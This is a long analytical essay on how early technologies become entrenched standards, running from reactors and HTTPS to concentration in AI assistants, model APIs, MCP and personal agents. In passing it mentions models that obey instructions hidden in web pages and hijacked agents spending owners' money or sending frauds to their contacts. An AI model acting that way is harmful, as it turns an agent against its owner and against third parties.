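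The safety argument against light water reactors starts with the compact core that made them attractive for submarines. Fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and a small, powerful core that loses its cooling water can melt within hours. This happened at Three Mile Island in 1979 and at Fukushima in 2011. A large graphite core cooled by gas heats up more slowly. In 2023, engineers cut the power to the cooling systems of a modern gas-cooled plant at Shidao Bay in China, and its reactors cooled down by themselves. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* calls light water "not inherently safe" and argues that dependence on it kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

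However, no electricity company could have bought the Shidao Bay design in 1963, and the rivals that did exist had accidents too. An air-cooled military reactor caught fire at Windscale in England in 1957. In 1969, fuel melted in a gas-cooled reactor at Saint-Laurent in France and in a Swiss reactor at Lucens that used heavy water and gas. Britain's early gas-cooled stations also lacked the containment buildings that surround American reactors. The number of accidents alone doesn't show which type is safer, because light-water plants account for most of the world's reactor operating time and would have more accidents even if they were equally safe.

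Light water's early lead arguably absorbed the money and experience that could have produced a safer reactor, but there is little basis for saying that it beat one that already existed. By Liebowitz and Margolis's test, choosing light water was probably not a remediable mistake, because nobody knew at the time how the alternatives would turn out. AI may repeat this pattern if research concentrates on making one kind of agent safer and neglects designs that would need fewer safeguards. Regulators can unintentionally add to the effect. US licensing rules grew up around light-water plants, which made those plants safer but left developers of other designs with more to prove.

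### How often early leaders lose

Famous cases are a biased sample because early leaders that soon lost to something better attract less attention. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) addressed a similar bias in research on being first to market. Earlier studies had relied on surviving firms and so left out the pioneers that failed. Golder and Tellis used historical records on about 500 brands in 50 product categories. They found that 47% of pioneers had failed, that pioneers had an average market share of 10%, and that pioneers still led only 11% of the categories.

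The brands that led during a market's early growth did much better than the pioneers, even though they had entered 13 years later on average. Being ahead when most buyers arrive therefore looks like a durable advantage, while being first does not. For example, Sony's Betamax video recorder reached the market before VHS, but JVC shared VHS with several large manufacturers and offered tapes long enough for a football game. VHS was well ahead by the time film rental made it important to own the same system as everyone else.

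For markets with network effects, the best evidence is a study of 19 computer markets by Tellis and colleagues, in which better products usually overtook the leader. On average, a product took the lead in sales 2.2 years after taking the lead in quality. The gap was two years in personal finance software, whose users rarely exchange files, and four or five years in spreadsheets, network operating systems and some other markets with stronger network effects. Network effects seem to have delayed better products but not stopped them.

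However, in 18 cases a product took the lead in quality and no change in market share followed. Eight of these were harmless because the product already had the larger share, and in four the data may have ended too soon to show a change. Tellis and colleagues attribute the remaining six to small brands or brief advantages. But lock-in would also keep a better brand small, so these six may include the cases that matter most.

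Tellis and colleagues even argue that network effects can help better products win. Some buyers study the products and others copy their colleagues, so the careful buyers' choices spread. This works only if there are enough careful buyers. Suppose everyone starts with the old product and chooses again every three years. Careful buyers pick the better product, while each of the others copies the majority among five randomly chosen colleagues. If 30% of buyers are careful, the better product's market share reaches 41% in the second round, 54% in the third, and eventually nearly 100%. If only 10% are careful, its share levels off at about 11%.

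The second figure seems more realistic for safety, which buyers find harder to judge than speed or ease of use. Tellis, Yin and Niraj (2014) concluded from the same 19 markets that regulators mostly don't need to step in to keep competition healthy. That conclusion may not apply to safety, and even for ordinary quality, the outcome may depend on timing. Gretz and Basuroy (2013), in *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, studied US video games from 1995 to 2007 and found that quality and network effects both mattered, but that their strength varied over the life of a product generation.

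### The web's move to HTTPS

An unsafe default once dominated the web but later lost to a safer one. HTTP, the original protocol for fetching web pages, sends them unencrypted, so anyone who controls part of the connection can read or change them. HTTPS encrypts the traffic and makes the site prove its identity with a certificate. Netscape introduced it in 1994, but for two decades many sites used it only for payments and passwords, if at all.

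Then adoption sped up. In December 2015 a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began offering free certificates to the public. At that point Firefox users loaded fewer than 40% of pages over HTTPS. The share reached 58% by June 2017 and 81% by February 2020.

Free certificates with automatic renewal spared site owners a fee and a chore that small sites often got wrong. Browser makers added pressure. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began to label HTTP pages "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it extended the label to all HTTP pages. The warnings cannot explain the whole rise, because Firefox's figure was already around half when the first ones appeared. Google's search engine had also ranked secure sites slightly higher since 2014, and the main browsers supported HTTP/2, a faster version of the protocol, only over encrypted connections. Even site owners who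 didn't care about visitors' privacy now had reasons to switch. These changes overlapped too much for anyone to separate their effects.

None of them would have worked so well without backward compatibility. Browsers had supported HTTPS for years, so visitors had nothing to install. A site could turn on HTTPS while still answering HTTP requests, and redirect old links to the secure address. Hardly any site had to wait for others to switch, although pages with outside advertisements or scripts needed those suppliers to support HTTPS too.

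But compatibility with HTTP left a security gap. As long as a browser still accepted HTTP, an attacker who intercepted the first request could keep the visitor on the insecure version. Engineers addressed this separately, with a setting that lets a site make browsers refuse HTTP on later visits. Chrome still tried HTTP first for typed addresses until 2021, by which time most web traffic had already moved to HTTPS.

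### Why some leads lasted

It would be natural to expect the rivals with the largest advantages to win. The cases do not bear this out.

| Early leader | Did people know of a better rival? | Could one adopter move alone? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| QWERTY | Disputed | Yes on a computer, after weeks of relearning | Still the standard |
| Small coal wagons | Yes | No | Lasted until nationalisation |
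| Light-water reactors | Not clearly | Yes, but with little experience to draw on | Still the standard |
| Lotus spreadsheet | Yes | Yes, because rival programs could read each other's files | Lost its lead four years after Excel became better |
| HTTP | Yes | Yes, in most cases | Mostly replaced within about five years |

The better product had a good chance where one adopter could switch without losing contact with everybody else (third column). This explains the outcomes better than how much adopters stood to gain. Coal wagons survived although replacing them would have saved a great deal of money, and HTTPS spread although it did little for the typical site owner. Tellis and colleagues suspect that being able to switch this way also helped Windows replace DOS so quickly, since Windows could run DOS programs.

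In some cases other people's choices make the safer option unusable. Puffert describes farmers who would like to control pests with predatory insects rather than chemicals, but cannot until their neighbours also stop spraying, because spray drifts over from nearby fields and kills the insects. Careful AI agents could face the same problem if they have to deal with other people's careless agents.

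The keyboard shows that being able to switch without waiting for others is not enough. Anyone can change a computer's keyboard layout in a minute, but they must then relearn how to type, for a gain that may be small. With HTTPS, other people took on most of the work. Let's Encrypt supplied the certificates, and a few browser makers rewarded the sites that switched and embarrassed those that did not. Google could put this pressure on sites partly because so many people used Chrome. A dominant product in one layer of the web thus helped to remove an unsafe default from another, and its owner gave up little. Railway managers had no such power over the collieries' wagons, and General Electric and Westinghouse had good reason to keep selling light-water reactors.

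## Has cheap early access made any AI product the standard?

General Electric and Westinghouse lost money on about a dozen reactors and helped create a standard that has lasted sixty years. AI companies have also offered very cheap and often free access, and the price of an answer of a given quality has fallen enormously. But cheaper computing gives no company an advantage if its rivals' costs fall as well. Low prices can explain why a company leads only if it charges less than its rivals can match, or sells below cost to sign up users early.

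### Cheaper computing and sales below cost

The best price data come from *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), which tracked the prices of several hundred models on the OpenRouter marketplace from July 2023 to December 2025 and matched them to benchmark scores. The price of the cheapest model about as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, fell to roughly a thousandth of its original level in two years. But customers did not pay less per token, because they kept moving to better models. Through 2025 they paid about $1 per million tokens for the text they sent and $2 to $4 per million for the text they got back.

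The market for open models suggests that much of this fall in prices reflects lower costs. Anyone can download an open model and sell access to it, and in late 2025 OpenRouter listed 14 open models with at least ten sellers each. A host that sold below cost to win customers would have little hope of recovering the money later, because those customers could get the identical model from another host. Prices should therefore stay fairly close to what the model costs to run. They are only a rough guide to costs, because hosts charge surprisingly different prices for the same model and some may be using investors' money to sell below cost.

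Closed models, which only their makers and a few partners can sell, cost users far more than open ones. Demirer and colleagues compared 152 models and found that open models were about 87% cheaper after adjusting for benchmark score, age, maker and other features. If a closed model cost as much to run as an open one of equal ability, its maker would be charging more than seven times the running cost. Closed models may well be larger and more expensive to run, so the real margin is probably smaller. Even so, such a large price gap makes it unlikely that their makers sell API access for less than the computing costs.

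Closed models also tend to keep their launch price. In a given week, 1.8% of them changed price, compared with 5.5% of open models, and a new version usually cost about the same as the previous one. So far, sellers of API access have not started with low prices and then raised them.

*How should AI be priced?* (TSE, 2026), from the Toulouse School of Economics, nevertheless infers from these prices that providers are putting adoption ahead of short-term profit. It draws on an economic model by Alex Smolin and two co-authors. A provider cannot see what each customer does with an AI model, but it can often sum up a customer's demand in one number, the amount of computing they want. To make the most profit, it should then offer a menu of plans on which heavy users pay more in total but less per token. Consumer subscriptions look like this, with Anthropic's running from $20 to $200 a month. But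 the same companies charge developers a flat price per token, with no volume discount. In the economic model, a seller does that when it is maximising the total value of the service, including what customers gain from it.

The inference is about the shape of the prices more than their level. In the model, the price that maximises total value equals the cost of producing one more token, so a company could follow this policy without selling at a loss. TSE also points to a fall of around 90% in the price of GPT-4-class ability in its first 16 months, but falling costs would produce the same pattern. And if closed models sold at the cost of one more token, open models of similar ability should not be so much cheaper. TSE's reading is a plausible account of what the companies want, but it does not show that they subsidise developers.

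A company is more likely to sell below cost when extra use is free to the customer. Free users of an assistant bring in no subscription revenue. A flat-rate plan loses money on its heaviest users. In January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company was losing money even on its $200 plan because people used it more than expected. If a $20 subscriber uses what would cost $60 at API prices, the company loses money on that person if its computing costs are more than a third of the API price. Light users may make up the difference, so a plan can lose money on many of its customers and still be profitable.

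The most aggressive offers came in India. In July 2025 the telecom company Airtel began giving its 360 million customers a free year of the paid version of Perplexity, an AI search assistant. That autumn its rival Jio started to offer 18 free months of Google's paid Gemini plan, and OpenAI made its cheapest paid plan, ChatGPT Go, free for a year to Indians who signed up. These offers are penetration pricing, and the free periods are long enough for people to form habits and accumulate stored conversations before any payment is due.

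Company losses are weaker evidence of below-cost pricing than they seem, because a company can make money on each answer and still lose billions overall. OpenAI lost about $5 billion in 2024 on revenue of about $3.7 billion, but that loss includes the cost of training new models and paying researchers.

Most price increases have been indirect. In June 2025 the coding tool Cursor replaced a monthly allowance of 500 fast requests with $20 worth of model use. Heavy users ran through this quickly, and Cursor apologised and offered refunds the next month. Anthropic added weekly limits to its Claude subscriptions that August. ChatGPT began testing advertisements in early 2026. *State of AI 2026* (Huang, 2026), a summary of research by the data company Sensor Tower, reports that the number of advertisements shown grew more than sevenfold between March and May. These changes partly fit Farrell and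 Klemperer's "bargain-then-ripoff" pattern. But Cursor buys much of its computing from model companies and was passing on that cost, which it would have had to do even if its customers were free to leave.

### Assistants: half of the users, four-fifths of the sessions

ChatGPT is the largest assistant on every measure, but its share ranges from under half to about four-fifths. The table also gives a concentration index, which is the sum of all competitors' squared percentage shares. The index is 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

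| What the measure counts | Date | ChatGPT's share | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who use each assistant | May 2026 | 46.4% | 3,030 to 3,100 |
| Visits to websites | Mid-2026 | about 53% | at least 3,400 |
| Time spent, three assistants only | Spring 2026 | about 71% | about 5,600 |
| Sessions on websites and in apps, six assistants | September 2026 | about 81% | 6,600 to 6,700 |

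The first row uses Sensor Tower data reported in EMARKETER's *ChatGPT’s market share decline marks AI’s shift from models to distribution*. ChatGPT had 46.4%, Gemini 27.7% and Claude 10.3%, and the squares of these shares add up to 3,026. Tech Digest reports that every other assistant had less than 5%, so the remaining 15.6% can raise the index by at most 75. The market is about as concentrated as one with slightly more than three equal competitors.

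The last row comes from the marketing agency Graphite. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions across six services, and that no rival reached 10%. (The rounded totals give 80.7%.) By this count, the market is as concentrated as one with 1.5 equal-sized competitors.

Most of the difference comes from how often people use each product. Sensor Tower (2026) counts unique users across app and web, so somebody who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month adds one user to each. A count of sessions would add about 300 for ChatGPT and one for Gemini. ChatGPT's 1.1 billion monthly users and 61 billion sessions imply about 56 sessions per user per month, compared with 11 or 12 for its rivals. The two firms measured different months and slightly different sets of assistants, but that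 can't explain a gap of nearly five to one.

ChatGPT's share of time spent falls between its share of users and its share of sessions. Huang gives about 215 minutes a month per ChatGPT user, 120 for Claude and 100 for Gemini. Multiplying those by the shares of users gives ChatGPT about 71% of the time that people spend on the three. Its share of sessions may be higher because of how the companies count them. A website visit lasts until the user has been inactive for half an hour, but a phone app may record a new session each time the user returns, so checking a recipe five times while cooking could count as five sessions.

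Website visits have the opposite fault. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* puts ChatGPT at about 53% of visits to AI websites worldwide, down from roughly 76% a year earlier. But Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think* found that 83% of AI use took place in mobile apps in late 2025. If apps still account for that share, ChatGPT would need about 87% of app sessions to reach 81% overall. Graphite also took its figures from Similarweb. It could check the website numbers against the records of eight sites, but it had no way to check the app numbers, on which the 81% mainly depends.

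All of these measures probably understate Gemini's use. Google has built it into Search, Gmail, Docs and Android, so people can have it summarise an email, for example, without opening the Gemini app. Estimates for the smaller assistants are even less reliable. Apptopia, another data company, put Grok at 15.2% of the app market in early 2026 (Fortune, 2026), while Sensor Tower put it at under 5% of users in May.

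The measures agree more closely on the direction of ChatGPT's share. By Sensor Tower's count, its share of users has fallen steadily since September 2025 and first dropped below half in March 2026, as reported in June. Graphite put ChatGPT's share at 89% in late 2025, when it compared five services rather than six. ChatGPT's share has shrunk on every measure, even as its audience passed a billion. If the market had tipped, that share would be growing. The one contrary sign is that ChatGPT's sessions began to rise again in July 2026 after a flat year.

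Consumers evidently will switch assistants over a company's conduct, at least when the dispute is front-page news. In March 2026, OpenAI had made an agreement with the US Department of War, and Anthropic had declined one. Huang reports that Americans then deleted the ChatGPT app at up to three times the usual rate, and that Claude had more downloads than ChatGPT for five days. By May, Claude's share of American users had reached nearly 14%, up from 4.4% a year before. But ChatGPT has led the download charts every day since 5 March, and few unsafe defaults get as much publicity as that dispute did.

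Claude's new users have also become more likely to stay, with six-month retention on its website rising from 25% to 45%, according to *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds* (Rijo, 2026). The product may have improved, or leaving it may have become more inconvenient. If inconvenience is part of the reason, the next challenger will have a harder time winning Claude's users than Claude had winning ChatGPT's.

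Low prices do not explain these shifts well. The leading assistants all have free versions, so free access no longer sets any of them apart. Gemini has grown largely because Google could offer it to people who already used its other products. The nearest thing to a direct test is the free year of Perplexity offered to 360 million Airtel customers, a group a third the size of ChatGPT's whole audience. Ten months after the offer began, Perplexity still had less than 5% of the world's users. It might have had fewer without the offer, but the offer did not come close to making it the standard.

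### Model APIs: many leaders, loyal customers

Demirer and colleagues also studied which models developers use. Their OpenRouter data cover every day of 2025 and nearly every model on sale. However, OpenRouter's customers are mostly app developers and young companies, and about half of recent use was for programming. Their second dataset, from Microsoft's Azure cloud service, covers individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025. Azure's customers are probably larger and more established, but the only widely used models Azure offered in those years were OpenAI's.

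On OpenRouter, the leading company changed several times in a year. Anthropic reached half of all tokens in early 2025, Google passed it with just over 40% by the middle of the year, and xAI, the maker of Grok, took the lead after August. The popularity of individual models changed even faster. None of the ten most popular models of December 2025 had been on the market in February. Together they had about 30% of the traffic in September and about 60% in December.

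Part of this turnover is customers upgrading to a newer model from the same company. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash hardly changed. A provider that makes its next model safer can therefore expect many of its customers to adopt it within weeks, even if none of them choose it for its safety. A competitor with a safer model cannot expect those customers to switch automatically.

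Low prices were not enough for open models to win this market. Open models cost roughly a tenth as much as closed ones of similar measured ability. Demirer and colleagues say in their introduction that open models consistently account for less than 30% of tokens, but their detailed figures show the share rising from about 25% in January 2025 to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% by December. They suggest two possible reasons why the share isn't larger, neither of which would amount to lock-in: benchmarks may miss some of what closed models do well, or customers may worry about privacy, support and reputation.

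The study directly estimates how much traffic a host gains by cutting its price. Different companies host the same open model, so the researchers could compare the same product at different prices on different days, using more than 32,000 observations. The elasticity was −1.11, so a host that cuts its price by 10% gets about 12% more traffic and almost the same revenue. That is a weak response for identical products. Customers' own response may be even weaker, because OpenRouter's software automatically sends some requests to cheaper hosts. A company trying to become dominant this way would need to cut prices very deeply and wait a long time.

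xAI came closest. It released Grok Code Fast 1 in late August 2025 as a fast, cheap model for programmers and for a time let them use it free through several popular coding tools. The model quickly took much of the programming traffic, and Demirer and colleagues attribute the later decline of open models partly to its success. A very low launch price can clearly move users, then. Whether it can hold them is doubtful in a market where Claude and Gemini had each been on top earlier the same year.

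Markets for single uses look much more concentrated than the AI market as a whole. The index was nearly 8,000 for translation and between 3,000 and 5,000 for programming, health and marketing. An unsafe default could therefore become normal in health applications, for example, even if its vendor didn't lead the overall market. But the leaders changed in most of these categories too.

OpenRouter's customers can switch models more easily than almost anyone else. One account and one bill cover hundreds of models, and customers can switch by changing a name in their software or have OpenRouter fall back on another model automatically. A bank that buys directly from one provider would have to redo contracts, security reviews and staff training. The rapid turnover on OpenRouter is therefore closer to an upper limit on how fast customers switch than to a typical rate.

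The Azure firms behaved differently. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to about half in mid-2025. Most of those firms still put over 90% of their use on a single model, which suggests that they were trying the others out. Together with the firms that used only one model, they made heavy reliance on one model the norm. This does not necessarily mean lasting reliance on one company, because the data count two versions of GPT as separate models and exclude anything firms bought from Anthropic or Google outside Azure.

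Consumers seem to do much the same with assistants, trying several but spending most of their time in one. For safety, which product people rely on matters more than how many they have tried. But a customer who has already tested an alternative can switch to it quickly when something goes wrong, and a growing number of firms had tested one.

### The request format that helps its inventor's rivals

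OpenAI's lead among developers has eroded, but its request format has spread across the industry. In March 2023 the company let developers use the model behind ChatGPT in their own software, at a tenth of the price of its earlier comparable models. In this format, a program sends the name of a model and a list of messages, each labeled with its author, and gets back the next message. Thousands of developers built their tools around it. Companies with rival models then had to either ask those developers to rewrite their code or accept the same format.

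Most other providers chose to accept OpenAI's request format. Google offers a version of its Gemini service that takes OpenAI-style requests. DeepSeek, xAI, Mistral and nearly all the companies that host open models also accept them, as do vLLM and Ollama, two free programs for running models on one's own machines. In simple cases, a developer can leave OpenAI by changing only the address that receives the request, the access key and the name of the model.

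The low launch price probably helped, since it brought in many developers while they were deciding how to build. OpenAI attributed the price to a 90% reduction in its own costs, so it may not have been selling at a loss. But OpenAI gained less from its success than Microsoft did from Windows, because the format lets a newcomer with a better model use every tool that developers wrote for the leader, from the start and at almost no cost.

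The conversion is incomplete. Anthropic offers it mainly for testing and comparing models, and leaves out features such as the discount for text that a program sends repeatedly. Prompts that took weeks to tune for one model may also work badly on another. In March 2025 OpenAI introduced a newer interface that can store conversations on OpenAI's servers and run OpenAI's tools, and it recommends this interface for new projects. Because the interface does more of the work for developers, those who adopt it have more to replace if they leave.

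Easy switching does not in itself favour safer models. By editing three lines, a developer can move to a more careful model or to a cheaper one that obeys instructions hidden in a web page. The shared format covers how text is exchanged, while each supplier determines how its model behaves. A safer product has a fair chance to compete in this layer, but its supplier must still persuade developers to choose it.

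### MCP, the clearest case of tipping

The Model Context Protocol has come closest to becoming a standard that everybody must support. Anthropic published it in November 2024, free for anyone to use, and handed it to a new foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025. By then, the company counted more than 97 million monthly downloads of the official Python and TypeScript software kits and more than 10,000 active public servers.

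Download counts exaggerate the number of users. Many companies' systems download a fresh copy each time they test a program, so one busy team can account for thousands of downloads a month. Other software also downloads the kits without anyone requesting them. Support from Anthropic's competitors is better evidence. OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025 and Google announced its support in April, although each could have promoted its own protocol to a much larger audience than Anthropic's.

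OpenAI had tried earlier with plugins, which connected ChatGPT to outside services. It introduced them in March 2023, about twenty months before MCP appeared, when ChatGPT had no serious rival, and shut them down in 2024. Plugins lost to MCP even though MCP came from a company with a far smaller audience. A plugin worked only with ChatGPT, whereas an MCP server could work with any application that supported the protocol, so each new application made the next server more worth building.

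This is how a lead grows in Arthur's model, but price played an unusual part. Anthropic paid for the early work on a protocol it did not sell, so it had no discount to withdraw later. It could expect its own models to become more useful as the number of tools grew. MCP therefore had what Katz and Shapiro call a sponsor when adoption was most uncertain, and OpenAI and Google could adopt it without fearing that a competitor would charge them for it.

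The same openness that made MCP acceptable to rivals spread whatever was weak in its early versions to all of them at once.

### Personal agents: a race that has barely started

Meta and OpenAI both made personal agents widely available in the second half of 2026. According to *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (CNA, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with its agent, Muse, in a month and a half. That is about one person in forty. OpenAI launched its own agents, called Dots, in September for subscribers on its more expensive plans. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Fortune, 2026) reports that the company opened them to $20-a-month subscribers on 2 December. Dots can use the accounts their owner has connected to browse the web, send email and buy things without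 being asked.

Ten million accounts in six weeks is a fast start, but it is weak evidence of who will lead, because setting up an account takes minutes and many people who try a new agent will stop using it. Ten million is also less than 1% of ChatGPT's monthly audience, and OpenAI can now offer Dots to that audience, at no extra charge for existing subscribers. Meta has a similar advantage through its social networks. The open-source agent OpenClaw had drawn many enthusiasts before either company's product existed.

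Agents have more of the features that lead a market to settle on one product than chat assistants do. People can easily ask two assistants the same question and compare the answers, but few will want two agents paying the same bills or answering the same emails, because the agents could duplicate or undo each other's work. Shops and other services may also build for the most popular agent first. Subscribers who pay a flat $20 a month have no reason to ration what an agent does, so they may hand over more and more tasks, along with the access each one needs.

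The early rush also comes when people have the least experience of what can go wrong. Someone who connects a mailbox and a payment card to an agent in its first month is relying on its starting permissions, because the agent has almost no track record. How many accounts owners have connected, and how many agents are still active after six months, would be better evidence of a future standard than the number of sign-ups.

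### Which layers have tipped

By late 2026 the OpenAI-style request format and MCP had become standards, and competitors could use both for free. Cheap access helped the request format spread, but it has not given any single company a secure hold on assistants or models. The best counterargument is that ChatGPT has four-fifths of sessions, and habits on that scale could turn into lock-in as it stores more about its users' lives. But the market does not look locked in yet, since ChatGPT's share of website visits fell from about 76% to 53% in a year.

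An unsafe default is more likely to last in a protocol like MCP than in a product like ChatGPT. OpenAI can change ChatGPT's settings for a billion people in an afternoon, and competition gives it some reason to. No company can do that for MCP, because its rules are now built into thousands of servers that belong to different people.

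## Why do unsafe defaults survive once a product dominates?

Even when an unsafe default is easy to change, a company needs a reason to change it. Companies choose most of their defaults while they are trying to win a market, and early users and developers rarely reward caution. By the time caution matters more, customers have arranged their work around the product, and other firms have written software that relies on its behavior.

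### Why fast-growing products ship with weak protection

In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson blamed insecure software on incentives more than on incompetence. He argued that network effects, switching costs and the low cost of extra copies tend to produce one dominant firm, so a company that spends an extra year on security may lose the market. He considered the attitude often attributed to Microsoft, "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", perfectly rational in many such markets.

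Early versions of a platform are rough because vendors rush to release them. Vendors also leave out protections that make developers' work harder, because a new platform has to attract developers. Windows 95 and 98 shipped with little or no security. Windows NT had access controls, but they often made no difference because most programs ran with administrator rights, which let them change almost anything on the computer. Users bore much of the cost of supporting these systems.

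The makers of AI agents face similar pressures. A cautious platform annoys new users with requests for approval, and if it makes every toolmaker set up authentication, it will probably have fewer tools in its first months. The less safe design can therefore spread faster even if nobody decides that safety is unimportant.

Anderson also asked who pays when security fails. If an American customer disputed a cash withdrawal, the bank had to prove the customer wrong. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof was on the customer, and meeting it was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered widespread fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud because they spent the money more effectively.

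Insecure products sometimes harm people other than their owners. Anderson repeats the economist Hal Varian's observation that people might happily spend $100 to protect their own computers, but hardly $1 to stop criminals from using those computers to attack Amazon. *Information Security Economics*, a later survey of the field, likens the owner of an insecure computer to someone who burns coal and bears only part of the harm from the smoke. A hijacked AI agent could harm its owner by spending their money, and other people by sending convincing frauds to everyone in the owner's address book. Its vendor loses money from these harms only if a court or a law makes it pay, or if customers leave.

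Anderson's paper supports this argument with examples, mostly of winning products, but doesn't test it. Apple's Macintosh system of the 1990s also had little protection between programs, and it was losing the race for users. That race may therefore better explain why a whole industry neglects security than why the least secure product wins. But if all the serious contenders have an unsafe default, that is enough for one to become entrenched.

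### What a customer would have to leave behind

*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* lists things that make it hard to leave an AI provider, including past conversations and the personalisation built on them, the configuration of coding agents, MCP connections with their credentials and access policies, and prompts and tests that suit one model's behaviour. Some of these are much harder to replace than others.

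Stored memory matters most to individuals. Dorri and Zwick (2025), in *Memory Power Asymmetry in Human–AI Relationships*, argue that this memory makes people dependent on an assistant, because anyone who leaves loses a tailored service and must teach a new assistant their preferences. They expect stronger effects in long relationships that cover several parts of life, such as work and health. The paper proposes these effects but leaves testing them to others. If they are right, the people who have told an agent the most about themselves will be the least willing to leave it, even though they have the most to lose if an unsafe default exposes that information.

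Developers worry more about prompts, the written instructions given to a model. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts tuned for each of 11 models on the others. On average, models were 1.4% less accurate with a prompt tuned for another model than with their usual prompt. Prompts transferred better in *No Loss, No Gain* (2025), where those tuned on a DeepSeek model usually helped two other models too, though by less. Transfer also depends on which model a prompt comes from. In *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026), shortened prompts from one Google model worked on all five other models, with 97% accuracy on average, while those from one Qwen model worked on none.

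A prompt moved to another model therefore usually loses its fine-tuning but keeps working. Checking that it works may take more effort, since a company has to repeat its tests before trusting the new model with customers. But most companies can't avoid that work by staying with the same provider. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026), which describes migrations in a commercial product, reports that the retirement of proprietary models forces a migration roughly every 12 months. A safer rival could make its offer then, when the customer has to repeat its tests anyway. It would still have to beat the current provider's newer model, which is likely to behave more like the old one.

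The cost of moving long conversations to a new provider is probably only a weak source of lock-in. The new provider has to process the whole history from the beginning. In *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services*, Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a small model on a laptop and found that processing a history of 65,536 tokens afresh cost less than a tenth of a cent, although this was 237 times as much as continuing from a stored copy. Larger commercial models cost far more to run, but a customer who switches pays for this only once per conversation.

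Companies seem reluctant to replace an AI provider, and they add providers more often than they drop them. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* (2026) cites figures showing that only 11% of teams changed provider in a year, while the share of enterprises using three or more model families rose from 68% to 81%.

Market shares can change quickly even if existing customers stay. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI accounted for 62% of OpenRouter's traffic in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Their traffic nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion tokens a week to 13.2 trillion, while total traffic grew almost eightfold. Most of the change in share could therefore have come from new work going to other models. Some customers leave when the saving is large enough. The startup Lindy reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars, but a safer product will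 seldom offer such a saving.

### How experience with a model keeps a customer

A company's staff also learn an AI model's strengths, its typical mistakes and how best to correct them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes mathematically how this knowledge affects competition over two periods. In the first, only one developer sells access to an AI model. The developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose, for example by publishing documentation, tools or the model's weights. A customer then adapts the model for a product such as a coding assistant. In the second period, a rival developer arrives and the customer chooses between the two developers.

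If the customer stays with the first developer in the second period, its earlier experience divides the cost of further adaptation by 1 + *kQ*, where *Q* is how much people used the product and *k* measures how much that experience helps. If it switches, it can still use whatever the first developer disclosed, which divides the cost by 1 + *η*, where *η* is the level of openness. When fees are equal and the AI models are equally able, the customer stays if *kQ* is at least *η*.

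Openness makes the first developer's AI model cheaper to adapt, so people use it more and the customer gains experience that favours staying. But openness can also help a rival, because it gives the customer knowledge that makes the rival easier to adopt. The table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, in which the customer earns 5 per unit of use and the developer can charge either 2.5 or 0.5.

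| Value of experience (*k*) | First-period fee | Openness (maximum 1.5) | First-period use | Second-period choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 1.50 | 3.1 | Switches |
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 0.33 | 1.7 | Stays |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.29 | 5.1 | Stays |

When experience is worth little, the developer charges a high fee now and lets the customer leave, a strategy Xu and colleagues call Harvest. When experience is worth somewhat more, the developer keeps the high fee but restricts openness to make the rival harder to adopt (Defend). When experience is worth more still, the developer charges a low fee to encourage heavy use, and the resulting experience keeps the customer even though the developer is fairly open (Dominate). This is penetration pricing, and it means a cheap, fairly open product can be the one customers are least likely to leave.

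Forcing the developer to be fully open does not necessarily help. In the bottom row, a fully open developer could not keep the customer, so it would raise its fee to 2.5, and first-period use would fall from 5.1 to 3.1. Second-period use would rise from 12.9 to 14.1, because the rival would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues call the result an "openness trap" when the early loss outweighs the later gain. The trap can disappear if customers can transfer their experience to the rival.

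The model has no term for safety, so a safer rival gains from being safer only if that raises the customer's income. A small increase might not be enough, since the first developer could respond by disclosing a little less. But the customer in the model considers only current profit when deciding how heavily to use the product, while large companies can plan further ahead. *The Multi-Lab Enterprise* describes how JPMorgan avoided depending on one provider by building a portal for more than 200,000 employees that can switch between outside AI models.

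### What AI agents can and cannot move

AI agents may remove much of the friction of switching products. As *Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues, they are good at the practical work of migration but much less useful where users stay because others do. Moving to new payroll software, for example, is mostly practical work, and its success is easy to check by seeing whether payments go through.

There are early signs of this for personal data too. *LLM Agents Enable User-Governed Personalization Beyond Platform Boundaries* (2026) proposes that people download their data from each service and let their own agent use it. *Don't Start Over* (2026) reports only a minor loss from moving prompts that encode users' preferences through a chain of five models without returning to the users' original data. But exporting data still takes effort, and using a cloud-based agent means handing the whole archive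 to another AI company.

An agent cannot move some things at all, such as what a vendor has learned from a company's data and keeps to itself. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* also points to audit trails and legal responsibility. A payroll provider with years of correct tax filings offers some assurance about who will fix an error, and a new provider cannot import that record. Vendors may even block an agent that is trying to switch the company to a competitor, by limiting automated requests or demanding proof that a human is present.

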